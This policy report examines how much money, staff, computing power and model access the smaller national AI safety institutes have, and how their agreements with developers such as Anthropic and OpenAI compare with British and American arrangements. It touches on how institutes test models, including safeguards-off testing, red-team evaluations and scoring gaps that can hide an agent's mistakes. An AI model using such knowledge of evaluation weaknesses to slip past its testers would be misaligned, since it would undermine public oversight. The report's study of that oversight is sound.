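# The technical capacity of smaller national AI safety institutes

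## What is a national AI safety institute, and what does it mean to use a developer's disclosure?

A national AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced AI for a government, usually without power to compel developers. It mainly studies frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. The UK and US governments announced the first two institutes in November 2023. Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore, France, Australia and India have since set up similar bodies, most with a few dozen staff or fewer. These smaller institutes nearly always first learn of a new model from the company that made it. How much they can do with that information, beyond repeating it, depends on their staff, their computing power and the access the company grants.

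### Where the institutes came from

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes what the early British, American and Japanese institutes had in common. They were technical bodies inside government with no regulatory powers, and their mandate was the safety of advanced systems rather than AI in general. Their central work was evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can help somebody break into a computer network or make a pathogen. Their research, standards work and international cooperation developed around these evaluations.

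IAPS also notes critics' complaint that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. This closeness follows almost directly from the institutes' lack of powers, since an institute that cannot demand access to a model has to stay on good enough terms with the developer to be given it.

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the institutes' first year. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed the two founders in early 2024. In May, at the AI Seoul Summit, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of these bodies, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Its initial members were the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea,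 Canada, France, Kenya and Australia, and several joined before they had an institute. Canada and South Korea opened theirs in November 2024, France and India followed in early 2025, and Australia announced one in November 2025. France drew on existing laboratories, LNE (measurement and testing) and Inria (computer science), which had announced a joint AI evaluation programme in May 2024.

The EU's member of the Network, the AI Office, is a regulator as well as a technical centre. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that the Office can request information from developers and apply sanctions. The national institutes mostly rely on developers' consent.

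Both founding institutes have since changed their names and some of their purpose. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, a trade association's copy of the announcement, mentions a new criminal misuse team and a closer partnership with the national security community. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), a change that the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "US CAISI" is still the more convenient label for the office under both later names.

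The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses US CAISI, lists the office's duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Most are technical, such as making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating cyber, biological and chemical risks. The office must also represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which matters to smaller institutes abroad that might rely on its evidence.

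### What developers disclose

A developer disclosure is information about a model, a safeguard or an incident that the developer publishes or gives to a government in confidence. The best-known form is the system card, a public document in which a developer reports its own tests of a model at release. It typically contains scores on capability tests, a description of the safeguards and sometimes the findings of outside testers. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which are standing rules that they write and can change themselves. A framework lists the capabilities the company considers dangerous and the precautions it will take when a model reaches them.

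A risk report goes further than a system card by presenting an argument, with evidence, about how much danger a model or group of models still poses once precautions are in place. The public version may omit passages that would help an attacker or a competitor. Incident reports describe something that went wrong. Companies have published some of them, and AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) notes that Silicon Valley firms have this year disclosed their models' involvement in cyberattacks. A government may learn of other incidents privately or not at all. Internal protocols (how a company monitors its own AI agents, who can halt a training run, how it guards the model's parameters) are mostly confidential, and outsiders tend to see only summaries.

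Commercial secrecy explains much of this. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that competition keeps much knowledge about frontier capabilities inside the companies, and that even the public part circulates more among experts than among government departments. National security is another reason, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon is itself dangerous. Governments that have agreements with developers see more. The UK's AI Security Institute claims "privileged access" to developers' approaches to development, and the US agreements provide for information-sharing. An institute without such an agreement starts from the published documents, while one with an agreement may learn things it cannot share with its own public or with institutes abroad.

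### Four levels of use

An institute can read a disclosure, question it, rerun the tests behind it, or test the model by its own methods. These options vary widely in cost.

Reading a disclosure means understanding it well enough to explain it to ministers. Suppose a system card shows a new model finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, and the finance ministry wants to know by Friday whether the banks should worry. One or two people who know how such tests work can give a decent answer with no access to the model and almost no computing power. This is the least demanding use of a disclosure, but a government can still be unprepared for it. According to IFP, after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting, and the federal cybersecurity agency still had no access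 to Mythos weeks later. An agency without access has little more than the developer's documents to work from.

Questioning means finding what a disclosure leaves out and asking the developer about it. It requires staff who have run evaluations themselves, because the gaps are hard to spot without that experience. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the testing of AI agents, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking will count the task as solved even if the agent made a huge mistake on the way. An institute that knows this can ask whether anyone at the company read the agent's steps, how many runs they read and what they found. This takes staff time and a contact at the company who answers. The company usually has no obligation to answer, and any answer is another disclosure that the institute must either trust or check.

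Rerunning means repeating the developer's own tests. Say a developer reports that its model solved 40 percent of a set of hacking exercises, and the institute repeats them and gets 25 percent. Either the claim was too high or the institute was worse at elicitation, the prompting, tooling and tuning needed to bring out what a model can do. IFP observes that performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps. Finding a model's highest capability therefore takes experiments with different set-ups. To tell the two explanations apart, the institute needs the exercises, the scoring rules, the prompts, the scaffolding and the same version of the model, as well as engineers and enough computing power for many runs. The institute mostly pays for queries if it reaches the model through a company's interface, but it needs chips if it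 hosts the model itself. The UK institute publishes much of its own testing software, including a tool called Inspect, which spares others some of the engineering. A matching result confirms the developer's number but doesn't show whether the exercises were any good.

In independent testing, the institute chooses the question, builds the test, judges the result, and then compares its finding with the developer's claims. US CAISI, for example, did its own assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters. Independent testing requires test designers and engineers, and for the gravest risks it also requires biologists, chemists or people with security clearance, whom an institute may have to borrow from other agencies.

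IFP has estimated what this work would cost in the United States. Its full version of US CAISI would spend $24.6 million a year on developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million on monitoring the field and running the evaluations. At IFP's assumed all-in cost of about $350,000 per person, those sums would pay for roughly 70 and 39 people. Computing power works out to about 7 percent of the $84 million total. IFP wants a larger budget for the centre, so its top figure deserves some suspicion. But it also priced a "limited" version, able to run basic evaluations and set baseline standards, at $26 million a year, which on the same assumptions would employ a little under 60 people. American salaries inflate the dollar amounts more than the headcounts. IFP also expects that an evaluation suite, once built, can run for years before it needs a major update, so the burden should ease somewhat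 over time.

The levels are not strictly cumulative. An institute can test an open-weight model by its own methods but be unable to rerun the developer's tests because the developer kept the exercises private. Another may have a cooperative developer and all the test materials, but no staff who could have designed them.

### Kinds of access

The work an institute can attempt also depends on its access to the model. The most limited access is through the public interface, the same app or paid API that any customer uses. This requires nothing from the developer beyond an account. The tester sees only inputs and outputs, with all the safeguards switched on, and can start only after the model is released.

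Pre-release access lets an institute test a model before the developer offers it to customers or the public. This gives the institute time to warn ministers and the company time to fix problems. However, the developer may keep changing the model until launch, so a finding about the earlier version may no longer apply.

Safeguards-off access, in which the developer removes or reduces the model's refusals and misuse filters for testing, lets testers measure what the model can do. If a model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester still does not know whether it could help someone who later gets round the filters. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release on new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, developers "frequently" give US CAISI models with safeguards removed or reduced. The centre had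 by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

The deepest access is to the model's weights (its parameters) or to the company's internal records. With the weights, a tester can retrain the model to remove its refusals or examine its internal workings as it answers. Internal records, such as full transcripts of the developer's tests or logs of what its agents did, let an institute check how the developer got a reported result. *AI Safety Institutes* warned in 2024 that a voluntary promise of interface access might not be enough for a thorough evaluation, and that it matters whether testers can see inside a model and whether they get access before or after its final tuning.

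Open-weight models don't follow this order, because even the smallest institute can get their weights on the day of release without anyone's permission. The developer of a closed model decides who gets access, unless a law requires otherwise.

### The yardstick: London and Washington

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams whose size it does not give. It also has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion, and pre-release access to leading models. In an August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the institute calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world, which is consistent with the American figures. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*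 (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million but did not give a yearly figure.

US CAISI is far smaller than the British institute. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its current funding at $11.0 million and the administration's request for the 2027 fiscal year at $28.0 million. AP reports $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, while IFP's figure is $15 million because it includes part of a loan from a federal technology fund. NIST's budget slides and its description of the centre give no headcount. At IFP's cost per person, $11.0 million would pay for about 31 people if the centre spent it on nothing else, which would put US CAISI closer in size to the smaller institutes than to the British one. Its advantage over the smaller institutes is largely its access to models. The leading Western developers are mostly American companies, and they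 give models with the safeguards off to the US government. US CAISI can also call on evaluators from other parts of the government.

That advantage depends on voluntary agreements and on an office whose status is unsettled. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the centre in law. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By November the centre had no permanent director and, according to AP, had stopped publishing its research. For now, a foreign institute that had counted on reading US CAISI's assessments would have to ask for them.

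## How much money and how many people do the smaller institutes have?

The Japanese institute had about 30 staff at the end of 2025, and the South Korean one planned to reach the same size when it opened in November 2024, according to Asia Business Daily. Japan's Cabinet Office says in a briefing slide that its institute has overwhelmingly less money and fewer people than the British and American ones. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported in December that the government wanted to address this immediately. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the responsible minister, gives the Canadian institute's funding as C$50 million over five years. In June 2026, the department promised another C$50 million in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

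| Country | Host | Founded | Budget and period | Staff and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | February 2024 | ¥380 million, supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 | About 30, December 2025 | Cabinet Office; Asia News Network |
| South Korea | ETRI, a public research institute | November 2024 | — | 8 in November 2024, about 30 planned | Asia Business Daily |
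| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years from 2024; C$50 million more promised in June 2026 | — | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| Singapore | A university research centre | Early 2024 | — | — | — |
| France | Existing public bodies, including LNE and Inria | Early 2025 | — | — | — |
| Australia | — | Announced November 2025 | — | — | — |
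| India | — | Early 2025 | — | — | — |

A dash means that a figure is missing, not that it is zero or that the government keeps it secret. The other figures measure different things. Japan's is a single year's supplement, Canada's cover several years and include a good deal of funding for university research, and South Korea's headcount is two years old.

### Japan

The Japanese institute's secretariat sits inside the IPA, a public agency that answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. A July 2026 overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) mostly uses the agency's newer English name, the Innovation Platform Agency. The secretariat has three teams: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. The overview does not give the number of staff on each team, so the number of people who test models could be well below 30.

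Some of the staff have other jobs. The Cabinet Office's count of 31 includes people who also work at the IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute for the natural sciences. The director, Akiko Murakami, has led the institute since 2024 while working as an executive at the insurer Sompo, where she is now group chief data officer.

The institute also answers to many government bodies. Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations jointly founded it, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), and by July 2026 twelve ministries were taking part. The Cabinet Office leads a council that reviews policy for the institute, and Murakami chairs a steering committee that assesses its projects. Keeping seventeen bodies informed and in agreement presumably takes a fair amount of the small staff's time, but it also gives the institute access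 to almost every part of the government that might need its advice, including the defence ministry and the police.

The secretariat can get technical help from four national research institutes: RIKEN, AIST (industrial science), NICT (communications technology) and NII (informatics). A partnership agreement provides for joint research and for advice to the institute. A separate working group, drawn mainly from private companies, looks at uses of AI in particular areas such as healthcare and robotics. These arrangements give the institute expertise beyond that of its own staff, but the researchers work for other organisations with their own priorities.

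The ¥380 million in the table comes from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, which is extra spending that parliament approves on top of the regular budget, so the institute may have had other money too. At the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's slide, about ¥200 to the pound, it was worth £1.9 million, or roughly a thirty-fifth of what the British institute spends in a year. Divided among 31 people, it is about ¥12 million each, which would leave little for tests if it also had to cover salaries. The IPA and RIKEN may be paying some of the salaries, in which case the institute costs Japan more than the slide shows.

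In December 2025, Japan's government was planning to roughly double the staff of its AI safety institute from about 30. The increase was to happen "immediately" under a draft of the country's first basic plan on AI, which was due for cabinet approval that month, according to Asia News Network. The larger staff would develop a system for evaluating the safety of AI, among other tasks.

Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party wanted to go further. In an urgent proposal dated 19 December 2025, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言*, the party took the British institute as its benchmark and called for a Japanese institute that developers around the world would commission to evaluate frontier models before release. At first the institute would do this with other public agencies and private organisations, and later it would build its own technical capacity. The party also wanted more specialists,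 particularly in cybersecurity.

Taken literally, the British benchmark would require Japan's institute to far more than double its staff. The Cabinet Office says the British institute has more than 200 staff, about 90 of them specialists, with a target of 300. A Japanese institute of 60 would have less than a third of the current British headcount and be about the size of the "limited" American centre that IFP priced, although IFP's 60 are full-time posts and Japan's figure includes people with other jobs.

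The economy ministry (METI) gave its reason for the expansion in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (January 2026), a plan to drastically strengthen the institute. The plan states that the institute's staffing and budget have been weak since its foundation and that its safety and security functions are insufficient as a result. Ministries asking for money have a motive to describe the existing situation as poor, but METI oversees the institute's host and had little to gain from exaggerating the institute's failings.

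METI's plan falls under the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, within a programme that moves research results into practical use. One-off research money can pay for tools and contracts, but it is a less secure way to fund thirty more staff, whose salaries are due every year. The institute's July 2026 overview lists its executives and teams but gives no headcount, so it doesn't show whether the staff has doubled.

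### South Korea

The South Korean institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), and its first eight staff were all ETRI employees on temporary transfer. Asia Business Daily reported that the number was to rise to 18 by January 2025 and eventually to about 30. The newspaper considered the link with ETRI a limitation because it left the institute short of people for international cooperation and safety work.

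The director, Kim Myung-joo, told reporters at the opening that the institute would discuss safety standards with other countries, help South Korean companies sell AI abroad, and evaluate measures against deepfakes, for which it already had a 2025 budget. South Korea had also promised to sign memorandums of understanding (non-binding written agreements) with five other governments. Much of this is diplomacy and industrial support, and an institute of eight people that does it has few people free to test frontier models.

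The institute was to get outside help from a consortium of 24 companies, universities and research organisations, which launched on the same day with the institute at its centre. Kim said that each member had presented what it could contribute. The members may well know more about building AI than the institute's staff do, but some are companies with an interest in the test results. Kim also stressed that the institute would collaborate with companies and not regulate them.

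All these numbers date from launch week in late 2024 and reflect what Seoul planned. The institute may not now have the intended 30 people.

### Canada

Most of the Canadian institute's money goes to people who work elsewhere. A dedicated office in the innovation department handles policy coordination and international relations. Research is split into two streams. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds academic research, manages one stream and lets the investigators lead the work. In the other, the National Research Council (NRC), a federal research organisation, carries out projects that the government directs.

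CIFAR receives C$27 million of the original C$50 million (Hemmadi, 2024, *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*). The money pays for projects that bring together computer scientists and social scientists, and helps Canada's three national AI institutes (Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and Vector in Toronto) hire staff scientists to work on safety.

That leaves C$23 million for the government's office and the NRC's projects, or C$4.6 million a year over five years if the government spends it evenly and CIFAR's share covers the same period. By late 2025 the institute had started 13 projects in the government-directed stream, on subjects such as deepfake detection, robot safety and the risks of autonomous AI agents. Even if the office cost nothing, C$23 million would give those projects less than C$1.8 million each over the five years.

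At IFP's American cost of about US$350,000 per person, or roughly C$490,000 at C$1.40 to the US dollar, C$4.6 million a year would pay for nine people. At an assumed C$200,000 each, it would pay for 23. These are estimates of how many people the money could support if the institute bought nothing else, not counts of its actual staff. The institute has other commitments. In July 2025, for example, it signed a C$1 million partnership with the British institute to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. If that came out of the C$23 million, it used up more than a fifth of one year's money.

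In February 2026 Mark Schaan, associate deputy minister at the innovation department, described the first C$50 million to a parliamentary committee as an "initial investment", according to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026). The national strategy added a second C$50 million in June, which BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* lists among the commitments. The strategy assigns this money to tracking emerging risks, advancing technical research and conducting "transparent evaluations of AI models".

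The strategy's line on the institute gives no period for this money. The Prime Minister of Canada presented the strategy as a programme for the next five years, so the money probably covers five years too. If so, it adds C$10 million a year, and the two grants together provide about C$20 million a year until the first one runs out around 2029. The total would then fall to C$10 million a year unless the government renews the first grant.

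The strategy does not set out how much of this will go to the office and the government's own projects. Between them, they would have about C$9.2 million a year if CIFAR again receives 54 percent, and C$14.6 million if CIFAR receives none of the new money. The stated purposes suggest that at least some of the new money will go to evaluation, which the academic stream was not mainly designed to do.

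The combined C$20 million is about US$14 million, more than US CAISI's current funding. But US CAISI can direct its own staff to test a particular model, while much of the Canadian money supports research on topics that academics proposed.

On 3 December 2026, AI minister Evan Solomon announced a smaller sum, C$2 million, for the institute to research cyber defence, including attacks that use AI and the security of AI agents, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Days earlier, the government had disclosed an AI-enabled attack on some of its systems. Global News does not give a period for the money or make clear whether it is part of the June commitment or additional to it.

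### Singapore, France, Australia and India

Singapore's institute is based at a university centre. An unconfirmed figure of S$10 million a year has circulated for the institute. Even if confirmed, the figure could be the budget of the whole centre, which may also run research programmes unrelated to testing frontier models.

The resources of the French institute, INESIA, are also hard to measure, because it joins existing public bodies such as LNE and Inria, which already have engineers and laboratories. A budget line for INESIA alone could make France look weaker than it is, because it would leave out the salaries of people who do the technical work. Adding up the staff of the member bodies would overstate its capacity, since most of LNE's and Inria's employees do other things.

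Australia's institute is so new that an early headcount would mainly reflect how much of its first round of hiring was complete, and India's is less than a year older.

### What a headcount includes

Suppose two institutes each report 30 staff. The first has 20 full-time engineers who run evaluations and 10 people who write policy and deal with other governments. The second has 8 full-time engineers, 10 policy staff and 12 university researchers who each work there one day a week. The second therefore has the equivalent of 20.4 full-time staff, of whom only 10.4 are technical, which gives it about half the first one's capacity to test a model despite the same reported headcount.

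Published figures for the smaller institutes don't separate specialists from other staff. Japan's total of 31 includes strategists, evaluators and security specialists, not all of them full-time. The Cabinet Office's slide does give separate figures for Britain, where fewer than half of the staff are specialists. If the same proportion held in Japan, about 14 of the 31 would be specialists. This is only a guess, since small organisations often need a larger share of their staff for administration, while a secretariat that borrows staff from research institutes might have more scientists than usual.

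A government needs policy staff who can explain a system card to ministers and negotiate with a developer, but these staff can't do an evaluator's work.

Secondees, such as the first eight at the South Korean institute, may be excellent engineers, but they go back to their original employers. A secondee who has spent a year learning how to get the best performance out of a frontier model takes much of that skill with them, and the institute has to train a replacement. If the employer is another public body, the knowledge at least stays in the public sector.

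Part-time experts are useful for advice but less useful for evaluating a model shortly before its release, because the evaluations take days of continuous work and the release date is not scheduled around their other jobs.

Academics on grants differ from all of these because nobody at the institute can tell them what to work on next. By late 2025 CIFAR had announced ten short projects, on subjects such as misinformation and models that reflect human values, and two longer ones, on synthetic content in the Canadian justice system and on dialect bias. This may be good research, but the government cannot reassign the researchers if a developer discloses that its new model can break into company networks. Some of them would probably help in a crisis if asked. The government can redirect the NRC's projects more easily because it chose their subjects.

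For these reasons, the most useful figure would be the number of full-time staff who have run evaluations themselves and whom the institute can assign to evaluate a new model. The figures for Japan, South Korea and Canada don't include this number.

### Pay and hiring

Most of the evidence on pay is indirect, but it all suggests the smaller institutes would struggle to fill new technical posts even if they had the money. People who can test frontier models are often the ones developers want to hire.

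Asia Business Daily compared the South Korean institute's eight secondees with the British institute's staff of about 130. British salaries reportedly reached 200 million won a year (about US$140,000 at the time), which the newspaper said made it easier to attract talented people. Japan's Cabinet Office reported that the British institute had hired university professors and former employees of Google and OpenAI by September 2025. The British institute thus works with the smaller institutes but also competes with them for the same few people.

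The United States also has trouble hiring. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House committee in July 2026 that testing and evaluation experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted US CAISI to bring them in for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A short public posting may appeal to an engineer who already lives near the leading developers and expects to return to one. Japan and Canada can offer the same arrangement, but they have fewer frontier developers nearby to recruit from.

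Canada has more AI researchers to draw on than most countries, but its research organisations worry about losing them. Castanet's *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers* describes a letter that CIFAR and the three national AI institutes sent to the government in July 2025, warning of a "global war for AI talent". Funding was about to expire for a programme of 126 research chairs at 17 universities, and earlier holders had left for Elon Musk's company xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT. The organisations were asking for C$186 million over ten years, which gave them an incentive to emphasise the danger, but they did list specific departures. Those researchers left well-supported academic posts, which might be more attractive than a job in a government office.

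In response, the June 2026 strategy included funding for roughly 70 more appointments. This should help the Canadian institute indirectly, since its academic stream draws on the same researchers. But according to the letter, academics start looking for posts nine to twelve months ahead, so the new funding would mostly bring in people during 2027.

Secondments and grants are partly a way round the pay problem. A scientist from RIKEN or ETRI can work on AI safety without giving up a permanent position, and a Canadian professor can do so without leaving the university. The institute doesn't have to match the salaries AI developers pay, but it has less control over how long people stay and what they work on. Japan's plan to double its institute's staff will test this method, because thirty extra secondees would have to come from research institutes that need AI specialists themselves.

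### Computing power

The cost of a test depends on the model and the number of runs, not on the size of the institute, which puts small institutes at a disadvantage. This is true whether an institute pays for queries or for chips. Computing is a small share of the budget for IFP's full version of US CAISI, but it still comes to US$5.9 million a year. That is more than the entire C$4.6 million that the original Canadian grant leaves for the office and the government's own projects.

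Canada is spending much larger amounts on computing, but not specifically for its safety institute. Schaan told the senators that the country lags behind many of its G7 partners in national high-performance computing. He described C$2 billion of investment: C$700 million for private companies, C$300 million to help small and medium-sized firms pay for computing, and C$1 billion for public supercomputers. The national strategy promises a leading supercomputer as part of infrastructure that the government aims to have by 2031. Academics in the institute's research programme may have better access to computing for now, since an earlier phase of Canadian funding provided dedicated capacity for AI researchers.

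Two of the Japanese institute's partners, AIST and RIKEN, operate some of the country's largest research computers. The institute's summary of the partnership agreement lists joint research, advice and information sharing, but does not mention computing time. Joint projects may give the institute good access, but each one needs a willing partner and a place in the queue. The British institute has priority access to public computers, which matters most in the weeks around a model's release, when an evaluation delayed by a wait for computing time may arrive too late for ministers to use.

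## Which models can they test, and who decides?

Developers choose who may test a closed model before its release, and in 2026 the US government began to influence that choice. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore have agreed terms with American developers, but the published terms do not promise access to models before release. Britain has agreements that do provide for this, but its institute had no access to one of Anthropic's most capable models when the company launched it in September 2026.

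| Country | Main agreements with developers | Access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Anthropic (October 2025), OpenAI (May 2026) | Possibly: Anthropic has referred to "early access" |
| South Korea | OpenAI and Anthropic (both June 2026) | None by August 2026 |
| Singapore | Microsoft (June 2026), Anthropic (October 2026) | No priority access from Anthropic |
| Australia | Anthropic (April 2026) | Not in the text of the memorandum |
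| Canada | Cohere | — |
| France | — | — |
| India | — | — |

As before, a dash means missing information.

### What the agreements promise

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls the agency's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI the first of their kind. They set up a framework for the American institute to receive each company's major new models before and after public release, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). The British agreements are also voluntary, and The Indian Express reports that they give the British institute models before deployment.

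The Japan AI Safety Institute has two memorandums of cooperation, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI, but the summaries it has published don't mention access to a model. *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) describes an agreement to exchange information and best practices on how companies evaluate the capabilities, limitations and risks of AI models. *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) is vaguer, and describes a plan to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on safety evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity.

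Anthropic has claimed more than this. When it announced the Australian agreement, Anthropic (2026) compared it with its existing arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, "where early access and technical information sharing" had helped governments form an independent view of frontier AI. This describes all three institutes together, so Japan may have received early access, technical information or both. A summary can omit terms in the full memorandum, and a company can also give access without a written agreement. But neither Anthropic's announcement nor the Japanese summaries name a model that the Japanese institute tested before its release, so Anthropic's statement is fairly weak evidence that the institute has done such testing.

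South Korea made two agreements in June 2026. Under the first, the South Korean institute and OpenAI will share evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields, and exchange technical information for a testing system suited to the Korean language and Korean society. DigitalToday reported that they had not yet settled the specific tasks or a schedule. The second agreement is between Anthropic and the science ministry rather than the institute. According to DigitalToday (2026), it includes red-team evaluations of autonomous agents, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and the institute agreed to cooperate on them. Anthropic (2026) describes the agreement more narrowly, mentioning testing model safety in Korean with the institute and exchanging information on cyber threats.

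Neither agreement had led to a pre-release evaluation by August, when the science ministry said that all 42 models its institute had tested were already released. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* also found that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel for receiving a model before release, and the ministry didn't answer when asked whether it would introduce one. American policy can't fully explain this, because the institute also tests South Korean models. The government could presumably begin with domestic developers such as Kakao, over which it has far more influence than over American companies.

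Australia has published its full memorandum with Anthropic (Australian Government, 2026). One clause covers the Australian institute's work with the company, and it provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" to promote a shared understanding of emerging capabilities and risks. Most of the rest is about economic data, energy, data centres, supply chains and skills. The memorandum has no legal effect and commits neither side to future arrangements, although they may make separate agreements.

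Anthropic's announcement again went further than the memorandum. The company promised to share its findings on emerging capabilities and risks with Australia and to take part in joint safety and security evaluations. The memorandum doesn't mention joint evaluations, so an Australian official who wanted to hold the company to them would have to cite the announcement. The announcement doesn't say when the evaluations would take place, so a joint evaluation of a model that has been on sale for three months would satisfy it.

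Australia also signed a memorandum with Britain in May 2026. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says the two countries will share information on emerging capabilities and testing practices and do joint research. It does not mention sharing access to models. An earlier agreement between the British and American institutes did include shared access, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, so the omission may be deliberate. The Australian institute was still being set up when the memorandum was signed and would have had few people to use such access.

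Singapore's two agreements are the most explicit about access, though neither provides it before a model's release. On 12 June 2026, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator, signed a memorandum with Microsoft. They agreed to "explore ways" to get access to frontier models for safety and security testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. IMDA argued that earlier access would let trusted partners strengthen their defences before attackers could exploit a model.

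Microsoft was an unusual choice because, as IMDA acknowledged, it is not a leading frontier developer like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. It has its own models, called MAI, and its cloud service also offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An institute might therefore find it more convenient to test several of those models through one supplier. But Microsoft probably could not share another company's unreleased model without that company's permission.

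The agreement with Anthropic followed on 13 October. It covers model evaluation and incident response, among other subjects, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific region, said the agreement covers testing but does not give Singapore priority access to frontier models before their commercial release, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*.

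Singaporean organisations can instead apply to Anthropic's cyberverification programme, which gives access to the latest launched models for internal cybersecurity testing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* reported that Sellitto told reporters any organisation could apply. The institute is therefore in roughly the same position as any other applicant, such as a bank. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* described a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak, which lets approved organisations use launched models for software development and defence, and reported that the company was working to extend it to selected government agencies. Both programmes are for people who defend computer systems, so they would probably be of little use to an institute that wanted to find out whether a model could help someone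 make a pathogen.

Singapore's financial ties to Anthropic evidently did not secure early access either. GIC, its sovereign wealth fund, is one of the company's major backers and led a US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. The investment also gives the state a financial interest in a company whose models its institute tests. Anthropic is working to bring its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore, which may please customers who want their data to stay in the country but does not determine who can test the models before release.

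France and Canada each have a prominent AI developer, Mistral and Cohere respectively, and Canada's government has a memorandum with Cohere. As in South Korea, domestic companies are more likely than foreign ones to give early access to their models, but Canada would learn little about Anthropic's models from testing Cohere's.

### When the developer trains the evaluators

In the week of the October memorandum, Anthropic held a session with Singapore's institute to train experts from government and civil society in evaluating models and assessing their risks. A developer is in one respect the best teacher available, because its engineers have spent longer than anyone else getting its models to perform well. This skill, called elicitation, is one that small institutes find hard to hire for.

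However, developer-run training helps an institute rerun the developer's tests more than it helps the institute question them, because trainees may also pick up the developer's assumptions. For example, a company's hacking test might count a run as a failure whenever the model stops before the final step. An evaluator trained by the company may well score runs the same way and not check how far the failed ones got. A model that reliably completes nine steps out of ten could then look harmless, even though a moderately skilled criminal could do the last step by hand.

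One training session with a developer is unlikely to do lasting harm, and an institute can send the same people to train with another developer or with the British institute. Company courses would be more worrying if they became an institute's main source of expertise. This could happen fairly easily at an institute that cannot match industry salaries and therefore hires people with little testing experience.

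Smaller countries can also offer developers expertise in return for cooperation. Since 2023 Anthropic has worked with Singaporean institutions on projects that include red-teaming its models in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. An American company may have few employees who can judge whether an answer in Tamil is dangerous or merely odd. South Korea's agreements likewise emphasise the Korean language. The risk for both countries is that developers mostly welcome their help with languages and cultural context, and continue to leave evaluations of hacking or biological capabilities to the British and the Americans.

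### When another agency gets the model

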